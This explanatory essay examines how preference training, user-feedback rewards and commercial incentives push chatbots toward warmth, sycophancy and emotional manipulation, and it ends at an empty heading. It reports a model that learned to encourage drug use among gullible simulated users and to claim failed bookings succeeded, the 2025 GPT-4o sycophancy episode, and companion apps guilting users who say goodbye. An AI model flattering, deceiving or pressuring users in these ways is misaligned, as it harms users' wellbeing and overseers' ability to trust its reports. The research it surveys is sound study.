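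Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. Two answers give the same correct steps, but one opens with "Ugh, limescale is the worst!" Raters choose the warmer answer 55% of the time. The formula gives 55% when *d* is log (0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2, so the reward model will score the warmer answer about 0.2 higher.

When developers adjust the chatbot, they push it towards high scores but also limit how far it moves from its original behaviour. In an idealised version of this step, the odds of a warm answer change as follows:

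new odds = old odds × *e*^(β*d*)

The number β sets how strongly training favors the answers raters prefer. If the chatbot originally gave warm and plain answers equally often, a β of 1 would raise the share of warm answers to 55%, matching the raters' choices. A β of 5 would raise it to 73%, and a β of 10 to 88%. With a β of 10, users would get the plain answer only 12% of the time, even though raters preferred it 45% of the time.

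Some companies instead have a model draft several answers and show the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*N*. If half of all drafts are warm, a set of four will include at least one warm draft about 94% of the time. If warmth raises the score even slightly and the drafts are otherwise equal, the user will see a warm answer whenever the set includes one.

Real answers differ in correctness as well as warmth, and a reward model may give correctness much more weight. Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor correct answers, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-*N* selection made agreement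 with the mistake more common on those questions and less common on the others.

Preference training can therefore reduce a behaviour as well as amplify it, depending on which replies score higher. The experiment examined sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. It did not measure warmth, but the mathematics applies to any trait of a reply.

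Whether raters favour warmth is also uncertain. In the preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues scored, people slightly preferred replies with a less human-like tone, so training on those choices should make a model sound less human-like. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial preferred the warm models, but they were rating whole conversations rather than single replies. Kirk and colleagues suspect that preference training helped make models more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025, but deliberate character training could have had the same effect.

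### What a single conversation cannot show

A rater who compares two answers cannot report how they would feel after a month of such answers. The reward model learns only from these comparisons, so an effect that takes weeks to appear cannot change an answer's score. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those typically used in training, overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. Ratings from the first session of their trial would not have shown that the warm models became less appealing over time or that participants grew sadder at parting.

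In their results, engagement ratings and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth. This suggests that preference training based on first impressions might make a model warm but not effusive, close to the level of warmth most likely to create a bond.

Gausen warns that training on short-term preferences may select features that look beneficial at first but harm users' wellbeing later. The evidence that training selects such features is stronger than the evidence of later harm, because the trial found no detectable effect of warmth on emotional or social health after a month.

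Collecting feedback over a longer period would not necessarily solve the problem. If a user feels worse after a month, developers cannot easily tell which of several hundred replies contributed. Training a model to maximise return visits would also reward anything that brought people back, including making them feel guilty for staying away. Some researchers expect manipulation to become a bigger problem when training optimises for long-term outcomes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried training over up to ten steps of a conversation, but the training was too unstable to show whether this is true.

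### Training on users' own feedback

Companies can also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give during ordinary conversations. These ratings cost nothing to collect, and they come from the people the company wants to please. But this means that a user with a mistaken belief also rates the reply that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models will become more sycophantic when the same person writes the question and rates the answer, though they did not test this.

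To study the risks of user feedback, Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model that played the users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave it good ratings for encouraging them. In another, users could not see that a booking assistant's software had failed, and they tended to give the assistant bad ratings if it told them.

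The model behaved well in both settings at first. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and the booking assistant was claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

Most people would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who did so to 2%. The model learned to encourage drug use among those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The users' background descriptions hinted at who was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the result held without these hints.

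Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting it led the assistant to stop lying about bookings and instead try to talk users out of making them. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

No real users took part, and the researchers chose settings in which bad behaviour would earn good ratings. The experiment therefore shows what training can produce when some users reward harmful replies, but not how often real users do so. The models are also small and old by current standards. Still, the result exposes a weakness in testing that applies to social cues. If a model learned to act hurt only when very lonely users said goodbye, a test that averaged results over all users could easily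 miss it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a problem with user feedback in a real product when it released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

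OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

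An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose a reply that corrects the user scores 0.5 points higher than an agreeing reply on the main signal, but 0.8 points lower on user ratings. If user ratings count for 0.3 times as much as the main signal, the agreeing reply gains only 0.24 points from them, so the correction still scores higher overall. If they count for 0.7 times as much, the agreeing reply gains 0.56 points and scores higher overall, even though the main signal still favours the correction by 0.5 points.

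Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

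By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

OpenAI said in its first account, a few days before the fuller one, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That fits the argument about single conversations, since users liked the update in brief tests. But the company made several changes at once and published no results that separate them, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

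### Does warmth itself make models less accurate?

If warmth and agreement are linked in human writing, a company could make a model less reliable by training it to sound kind, even without using any ratings. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer, and told it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o.

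The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, with error rates 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, more than the average increase on any of the four sets of questions. The gap was 11.9 points when the user also said they were sad, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

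Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused the damage. But a concise style might improve accuracy and hide harm from the fine-tuning, so training on the conversations' original replies would be a better comparison.

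Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three small models on about ten times as many conversations, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. Training on the original replies often did as much damage as training on the warm ones. On the question sets that both studies used, which cover general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, the published scores for the two versions differ by less than half a percentage point on average. They conclude that the main problem was training on conversations that did not resemble the test questions.

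Their result is a serious challenge to the claim that warmth makes models less accurate, but it is weak evidence about whether warmth makes them more sycophantic. On their sycophancy test, the three models gave a non-sycophantic answer only 4% to 6% of the time before fine-tuning, so they had almost no room to get worse. Kirk and colleagues' steering vector is better evidence of a link between warmth and sycophancy, because it made a model both warmer and much more sycophantic.

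The studies also used different models, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on larger ones, which may withstand fine-tuning better. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used training examples that resembled the test questions, and warm training then did little harm to most accuracy scores. However, it lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether they contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. Versions trained to vary their tone with the task did better on that test, but it had only 125 questions.

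Prompting a model to be warm avoids damage from fine-tuning because it leaves the model unchanged, but it can evidently affect much more than tone. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its score on general-knowledge questions fell from 73% to 62%. A prompt that asked for warmth only in response to emotional messages avoided the drop. The first prompt also raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, which the researchers attribute to its detailed wording helping the model to reason.

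Shi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that directly rewarded empathy, which is the closest of these methods to preference training. Empathy rose, but factual recall and honesty fell. They call this analysis preliminary because they did only one training run on one small model.

### Why longer use pays

A companion app can earn money from subscriptions, one-off purchases or advertising, and each gives the company a somewhat different reason to keep users attached.

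With a subscription, the company gains when fewer people cancel. If a fixed share of subscribers cancels each month, then:

average income per subscriber = monthly price / monthly cancellation rate

If a chatbot subscription costs $10 a month and 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber pays $100 in total. If a warmer manner in the chatbot lowered the cancellation rate to 8%, the average would rise by a quarter, to $125. These figures are illustrative and leave out costs. Every reply uses computing power, so a subscriber who chats for five hours a day costs more to serve than one who chats for ten minutes, though both pay the same fee. The company would profit most from a subscriber who never wants to cancel and doesn't chat very much.

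Purchases and advertising depend more directly on use. An app that sells outfits for an avatar, or virtual gifts for a companion, has another chance to make a sale each time the user opens it. An app that shows an advertisement every ten minutes earns six times as much from an hour-long conversation as from a ten-minute one. Free users can also be valuable if some later subscribe or if their conversations help improve the model. Williams and colleagues point out that training a model to optimise for satisfaction or engagement suits a company's commercial interests because it can increase use of the product.

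The incentives are weaker when people pay for an assistant to help them get work done. An accountant who needs a formula wants it quickly, and extra conversation wastes her time and the company's money. But general-purpose assistants also have users who come to talk, and their makers look at how people use them. OpenAI says its small-scale tests of new models cover "usage patterns" as well as ratings, though this doesn't mean it tries to make conversations longer.

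Companies also have reasons not to encourage attachment too strongly. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, and such cases can cost a company far more than the subscriptions it would lose if users were less attached. None of the experiments described here measured revenue, so they cannot show how much a particular social cue is worth to a company.

### What companies intended

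A company can profit from a cue it didn't plan, so an incentive alone is weak evidence of intent. The intent is clearest in companion apps. Ibrahim and colleagues describe Replika and Character.AI as explicitly designing their models for friendship and romantic intimacy. According to Xiao and colleagues, designers' ordinary purposes include simulating companionship, encouraging participation and making a system easier to use. Adding a portrait, a recorded voice or a memory of past conversations also takes deliberate work, although a company may add memory mainly because it is useful.

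The sycophancy of GPT-4o, by contrast, seems to have been unintended. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged such behaviour, and the company withdrew the update within days. It had wanted to improve the model's default personality, but its measure of success also rewarded flattery.

Many cues probably fall between these cases. For example, a team might compare two versions of a chatbot and keep the one whose users return more often, without noticing that it sounds disappointed whenever someone says goodbye. The team did not ask for that behaviour, but if they later notice it in conversations and leave it in place, they have chosen it.

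## When a social cue counts as manipulation

Warmth is not manipulative in itself. Good teachers and nurses are warm, and so are many shopkeepers, whose friendliness also helps them sell. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when influence becomes manipulative, and these tests give different results for some ordinary chatbot behaviour.

Three invented cases show where they differ. When a student returns to a language-tutoring app after skipping a week, the tutor writes, "I'm so glad you're back!" A woman tells her companion app at midnight that she is going to bed, and it replies, "I'll be lonely without you." A retailer's shopping assistant asks a man looking for a pram about his new baby, sympathises over the lost sleep, and then recommends the retailer's own brand.

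The common idea that manipulation bypasses reason is appealing but hard to turn into a definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). If bypassing reason means working without any deliberation, the definition fits only influences like hypnosis or subliminal advertising, at least as people popularly imagine them. It excludes the case of the woman with the companion app, who reads the message, thinks about it and makes a choice. If it means influencing someone by anything other than a reason, the definition also covers dressing up for a job interview and putting graphic pictures in a warning about smoking. Philosophers have therefore looked for a more exact definition.

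### Three accounts

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Its example is a man who loves martinis but thinks he shouldn't drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, they are tempting him but not manipulating him, because he knows what they are doing and can weigh it in his decision. If other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing he will see them, they are manipulating him, even though they steer him towards the choice he thinks is right.

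An influence can also be hidden when people notice it but misunderstand its purpose. Smokers who see a graphic health warning reasonably assume that a health authority wants them to stop. If it turned out that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to add the warnings so that smokers would switch to drinking, the public would rightly feel manipulated. Susser and colleagues add that manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how people make decisions, and that the practice is more worrying when it targets a particular person's weakness. Strictly, though, manipulation only requires that someone intentionally hides the influence and that it works.

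Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts instead from the idea that manipulators lead people astray. It compares belief, desire and emotion to levers that a manipulator can adjust, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. On this account, a person acts manipulatively when they try to move someone else's lever away from the setting that they, the manipulator, consider ideal. A man who passes on a false rumour that he believes is therefore not being manipulative, but Iago is when he makes Othello jealous, because he knows that Othello has no cause to be.

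Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, sets two conditions for manipulation. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for it. A father who gets his daughter to put on her coat by turning the task into a race has a good reason for wanting her to wear it, but he would have chosen the race whether or not it showed her that reason. On this account he manipulates her, though Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. Klenk first called this kind of influence "careless", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggests laziness and many manipulators plan carefully.

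### Where the verdicts differ

None of these philosophers discusses the tutor, the companion or the shopping assistant in these works. The table applies their conditions to each.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions (Noggle) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor is glad | Not if the student can guess why it says so | Only if the developer wants the student to believe or feel something unwarranted | Yes, if the developer chose the line simply because it brings students back |
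| Companion will be lonely | Not if the pressure and its purpose are obvious | Yes, if the developer thinks the user has nothing to feel guilty about | Yes, if the developer chose the line simply because it keeps users there |
| Shopping assistant builds rapport | Yes, if the customer doesn't realise that the chat is there to sell | Yes, if the retailer wants more trust than it thinks the assistant deserves | Yes, if the retailer chose the chat simply because it sells prams |

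The tutor's greeting is the mildest case. Most students will take it as they would a cheerful greeting from a gym receptionist, so nothing important is hidden. Feeling encouraged to return to one's French also seems appropriate. On Klenk's account, whether the greeting is manipulative depends on why the developer chose it. He suggests asking whether designers would still have picked a notification if it had not revealed a reason to the user. If they would have, because they only wanted people to use the app more, the notification is manipulative. (Klenk's own example, a meditation app, reverses the answers, apparently by mistake.) A developer who picked "I'm so glad you're back!" from twenty greetings because it produced the most return visits would fail this test, even if returning benefited the students.

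The accounts disagree most about the companion. Susser and colleagues consider a similar case, in which Uber sent messages such as "Are you sure you want to go offline?" to drivers who tried to log off. They judge that these messages were not manipulative, because the pressure was neither hidden nor much targeted at individuals. They say the same of open guilt trips. In their view, someone who gives in to a guilt trip they recognize either could not resist, and so was coerced, or could have resisted and simply acted on a bad reason.

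Klenk objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden, using a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel terrible, and she cancels. Her father hides nothing, but most people would call this manipulation. Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. This seems to make victims partly responsible for preventing it, and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be dealing with the manipulators.

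He is right about the guilt trip, and the companion's message is much the same. People can respond socially to a machine even when they know it is one, so a user may recognise the pressure and still give in. But secrecy may explain why some versions of the message are worse than others. Susser and colleagues accept that Uber's messages would raise a worry about manipulation if the company secretly timed them for when a driver had bills due. A companion that said it was lonely only on nights when its user seemed lonely would raise the same worry.

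Other philosophers treat some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is a good idea but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The companion also uses displeasure as pressure when a user wants to leave, but the patient, unlike the user, has to deal with a real person afterwards.

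Trickery and pressure look so different that it isn't obvious why both should count as manipulation. Noggle now argues, in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), that both work by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. If the woman thinks the app may really suffer, the message has tricked her. If she doesn't think so and knows she ought to sleep, but stays because leaving feels unkind, it has pressured her. It is less clear that all manipulative pressure works like this. Janice might calmly decide that a holiday isn't worth her parents' distress, in which case she wouldn't be acting against her better judgement.

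The shopping assistant can count as manipulative under all three accounts. How clearly its influence is hidden depends on what the customer understands, since he may know that the assistant belongs to the shop and still not realise that the questions about his baby are part of the sale. Klenk accepts that his account makes many ordinary sales manipulative, because sellers seldom aim to reveal buyers' reasons to them. He doesn't see this as a fault, because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral description and leaves its morality for separate argument. So calling both the tutor and the companion manipulative in his sense does not establish that either did anything wrong.

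Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, identifying what people object to in an influence matters more than agreeing on a definition. That approach works well here. People would object to the companion because it makes someone feel guilty for going to bed, and to the shopping assistant because its sympathy conceals a sales technique. Few people would object to the tutor unless they learned that it only told students it was glad to see them when their subscriptions were about to expire.

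### Intent when nobody wrote the line

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation must be intentional because people expect not to notice some influences on their choices, but don't expect anyone to interfere with those choices on purpose. Noggle's 1996 account also requires someone who is trying to lead the victim astray. Yet a developer could train a companion chatbot to maximise the length of conversations and find that it has started telling users it will be lonely when they leave, even though nobody wrote that sentence or wanted anyone to feel guilty.

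The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar algorithm, which tests different versions of a digital platform and keeps whatever increases engagement. One could say that manipulation never requires intent, or that it always does, in which case the algorithm doesn't manipulate. Some philosophers prefer to say that technology manipulates in a looser sense. Others attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. One problem with requiring full intent is that a company could avoid the charge by letting an optimiser choose its sentences.

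Intent is less clear-cut between people, too. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want to get someone to do something and be reckless about how they do it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, though she has no conscious wish to do so. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes looking at non-accidental influence, a category meant to include generative AI. The lonely companion fits this description, since training kept the line because of its effect on users.

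The intent or lack of care could lie with the model, the developer that trained it, or the operator, the business that offers it to the public. Klenk doubts that machines can aim to reveal reasons, because he thinks most of them cannot even understand causes. He suggests that all their influence may therefore be manipulative. His argument predates current chatbots, which explain causes and reasons fluently, although philosophers can dispute whether chatbots understand what they explain. The argument may also conflict with his other condition, that a manipulator must aim at some effect, such as keeping someone in a conversation. A machine that cannot aim to reveal reasons may be equally unable to aim at that effect, in which case it does not meet his definition of manipulation.

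Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that encouraged drug use only among the few simulated users who rewarded it. The chatbot behaved as though it were pursuing good ratings, and describing this as an aim may help predict what such a model will do next. But a model cannot compensate anyone or withdraw itself from sale, so someone else has to be held responsible for what it does.

Developers choose which behavior to reward in training, and they can test the resulting model. By Baron's standard, a developer is reckless if it rewards long conversations and never checks how the model prolongs them. OpenAI's release of a sycophantic GPT-4o update is better described as careless than as intentionally manipulative, because the company did not want the flattery and did not specifically test for it beforehand.

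With the shopping assistant, the intent may be entirely the operator's. A retailer that writes "Get to know the customer before you recommend our own brand" in the system prompt has planned the influence, even if the developer trained the model to be friendly for different reasons. But an operator that writes only "Be friendly" may not find out that the model makes people feel guilty for leaving until a customer complains or the operator reads the conversations.

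Outsiders usually have difficulty proving what a company intended or whether a particular user was affected, so Susser and colleagues also define "manipulative practices" as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. With this definition, outsiders can judge a companion app by what its makers should have foreseen, without access to their private messages.

### Whether expressed emotion deceives

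Susser and colleagues distinguish lying, which is asserting something false, from deceiving, which requires that someone comes to believe it. So if an AI system falsely tells a user "I'll be lonely without you," it doesn't deceive the user unless they believe it.

A label saying "I am an AI" would correct a user's false belief that a person is typing, but she could still be wrong about whether the companion can be lonely. Kirk and colleagues found that weeks with a warm model can make people slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. She could also be wrong about why the companion sends a particular message. If she assumes that it responds to the evening's conversation, when the company keeps it because it delays goodbyes, she is misled about its purpose.

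A sincere speaker needs some reason to think that a statement is true, and selecting a line in training for its effect on users does not provide one. So a developer can't show that "I'm glad" is sincere just by pointing out that philosophers disagree about whether machines could have feelings and that the line is therefore not known to be false. The companion's claim is harder to defend than the tutor's because many chatbots compute nothing between messages. Even someone who thinks that a running model might have feelings has little reason to think that it is lonely while its user sleeps.

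Some users feel guilty without holding a false belief. They have not been deceived, but on Noggle's account they may still have been manipulated, because the guilt is misplaced. Klenk gives the example of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk cites the philosopher Allen Wood, who finds manipulation without deception "more appalling than reassuring".

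Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another. Scale is one reason to agree. A human tutor who exaggerates her pleasure at seeing a student is offering a small courtesy to someone she can get to know, and who can get to know her, but a company can send the same exaggeration to a million students and measure which wording works best.

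### Fiction, comfort and emotion

Users of companion apps have often chosen the character's name, history and temperament, and a character who never missed anyone would be dull. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that it may not be wrong to play on emotions in drama or to mislead an opponent in a game. Sarah Buss goes further, arguing that manipulation is a pervasive and often valuable part of human life. Her main example is romantic love, which may require some manipulation. She denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse such influence.

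Consenting to a story does not obviously mean consenting to everything it is used for. A theatre audience agrees to be moved by an actor's tears, but not to have him stay in character afterwards and beg them to buy a season ticket. Likewise, the companion's message affects the woman's sleep, which is outside the fiction. She also consented when she installed the app, before weeks of conversation made the character matter to her. Many philosophers think manipulation makes consent invalid, so the company cannot rely on her decision to stay if guilt produced it. The defence that the user consented is much stronger for an adult who knows the company added such messages to prolong conversations, can switch them off without losing the character, and prefers to keep them.

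Another defence is that the comfort is real even if the sympathy is not. Klenk's *Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) opens with a woman in a café talking to an old friend who reassured her when she lost her job. The friend seems to be software, because he was oddly forgetful for a while, "but that has since been fixed". It would be harsh to tell her that the reassurance was worthless. Shlomo Cohen counts soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means as manipulation, but he concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad, because so much of social life depends on it.

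A common view is that manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits the person, which is why people still argue over well-meant nudges. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons: manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy, and it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who probably know less about their lives. The second reason is weaker for an AI companion with a year of stored conversations, which may know a great deal about its user. But the company decides what the companion is trained to achieve, and it has its own interest in that decision.

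Much of the comfort may not depend on the doubtful claims. "That sounds like an awful week, and you got through it" can console someone without claiming that the chatbot was worried about her. The defence would be stronger if users found such replies much less comforting than ones that claim worry. It would still apply only to messages that comfort people, so it would not cover telling a woman that she is about to make someone lonely.

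The remaining defence of emotional appeals is that good judgement involves emotion. Someone who felt no fear at a picture of a diseased lung would not be a better judge of whether to smoke, and moral arguments often ask people to imagine how another person would feel. A rule that chatbots must never appeal to emotion would prohibit much honest persuasion as well as manipulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accepting this still leaves open which emotional appeals are manipulative. Noggle's idea that an emotion should suit the situation gives a workable answer in many cases. If the companion had said, "You told me you have an exam at nine," the woman might have felt anxious, but about something that mattered to her. Her guilt about the companion's loneliness has no such basis. The tutor's friendly greeting may pass the same test, because a student who has missed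 a week may be more ashamed than the lapse deserves, and the greeting could help him decide more sensibly whether to carry on.

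## Emotional appeals that keep users from leaving

Real companion apps send messages much like the invented one about being lonely when the user goes to bed. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how often popular apps do this when a user says goodbye, and whether it keeps the user from leaving. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that they chose this moment because a goodbye clearly shows that the user wants to leave. If a man types "I'm off to bed" at midnight and chats with a companion until one, he has stayed an hour longer than he intended. Without the goodbye, nobody else could tell whether he meant to stay that late.

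A "dark pattern" is a design that gets users to do what serves the company instead of what they set out to do. For example, a shopping site might label the button for declining a discount "No, I like paying full price". The Center for Democracy & Technology has listed 37 dark patterns that apply to chatbots, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*. Some get users to pay or hand over personal data, so appeals made when a user tries to leave are only a small part of the subject.

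The study by De Freitas and colleagues is a working paper, and other researchers were still citing it as a preprint in September 2026. However, the team registered the plans for its three experiments in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

### Do people say goodbye to chatbots?

Users can close an app without saying goodbye, so De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether they say it at all. The researchers searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" for "got to go". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot online since 2008. The figure was 11.8% for conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness and 11.5% for more than 20,000 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing companion.

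Longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because the researchers searched whole conversations and a word like "bye" is more likely to turn up in a longer one. However, searching only the endings would have missed users who said goodbye but were drawn back in. Most conversations ended without a farewell, so an appeal triggered by one would miss most departures, though it would often reach the users who talk the most.

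### How companion apps reply

The researchers then tested six companion apps from the Google Play Store, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion before sending a prepared farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The team did this 200 times for each app, each time with a new account or conversation. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

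The researchers classed 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps as manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts. The paper's abstract describes the audit as covering 1,200 "real farewells", but no real users took part. The abstract also gives a rate of 37%, which excludes Flourish. The rate across all six apps is 31%.

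The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of the 374 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt it | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Pushes for an answer by asking questions | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss by leaving | 16% |
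| Physical or coercive restraint | Writes as though the user needs its permission to leave | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.

It is debatable whether the most common tactic, "You're leaving already?", counts as manipulation, since a host might say the same to a departing guest. The two judges' almost perfect agreement shows only that they applied the same standard. Better support comes from a later experiment, in which members of the public rated examples of five of the tactics, including this one, as more manipulative than a neutral reply.

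The audit doesn't show why the apps reply like this. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI offer a huge range of characters, many written by users, and the researchers talked to popular ones. A character written as a jealous vampire may cling to the user because that fits the role. This can't be the whole explanation, since Replika offers a single companion, created by the company, and still made such appeals in 31% of its replies.

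De Freitas and colleagues think Flourish did better because it was built for wellbeing. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, which has social goals as well as commercial ones. But one app is weak evidence for a general rule, and the other apps' business models don't predict their behaviour well. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, but two of them had the highest rates of the five and the third had the lowest. The researchers leave open whether the appeals come from training, from developers' prompts or from something else, and whether designers know how common they are.

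UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that Character.AI users who try to delete their account see an automatic pop-up warning that they will lose "the love we shared". Somebody at the company presumably wrote or approved this fixed notice, so its origin is clearer than that of a chatbot's reply, which can surprise the company that runs it.

### Testing whether the appeals work

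To test whether such replies keep people talking, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 adults $3 each to chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion based on GPT-4. When the time was up, participants saw a notice with instructions to choose and send one of three farewells. Jessie then gave one of six randomly assigned replies. Participants could end the conversation immediately with a clearly visible button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

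The control group received a friendly goodbye that wished them a calm and peaceful day. The other five replies came from real apps in the audit. The table shows what participants did, on average, after each reply.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye (control) | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
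| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and says "you're not going" | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. The teaser about "one more thing" had by far the largest effect (Cohen's *d* of 1.31 for messages and 1.02 for time). The needy plea's effects were much smaller, at about 0.4.

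The paper's headline claim is that manipulative replies increased engagement "by up to 14×". People who got the teaser sent an average of 3.60 messages, nearly 16 times the control average of 0.23. The 14× probably refers to the increase, since the extra 3.37 messages are between 14 and 15 times the control average. The multiple is high mainly because people who got a friendly goodbye hardly ever wrote back. In absolute terms, the teaser added 82 seconds and between three and four messages, which averaged about five words each.

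The choice of control also makes the appeals look more powerful. The control reply, a wish for a peaceful day, closes the conversation, while the other replies all give the user something to answer. Jessie would probably have received more messages if she had asked, "Do you want that soup recipe before you go?", which involves no guilt or pressure. Without such a comparison, the experiment cannot separate the effect of emotional appeals from the effect of keeping the conversation open.

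Comparing the appeals avoids some of this problem. The most effective one in the experiment, a teaser about a secret, relied least on Jessie seeming to have feelings. It could work just as well in a newspaper headline, since anyone who wants to know the secret has to keep reading. The plea "I need you!" makes sense only if Jessie can need someone, and it was no more effective than "You're leaving already?" The teaser was one of the less common tactics in the audit, where apps used it in only about 6% of their replies to a goodbye.

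Participants also said goodbye only because a notice told them to, after a conversation they were paid to have. Someone who needs to sleep before an early shift might resist the teaser more easily. But people doing paid online studies often want to finish quickly and start the next one, which would have made them harder to keep. Each participant also saw only one such reply, and a user who sees a teaser every night may soon stop asking about it.

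### Why people stayed

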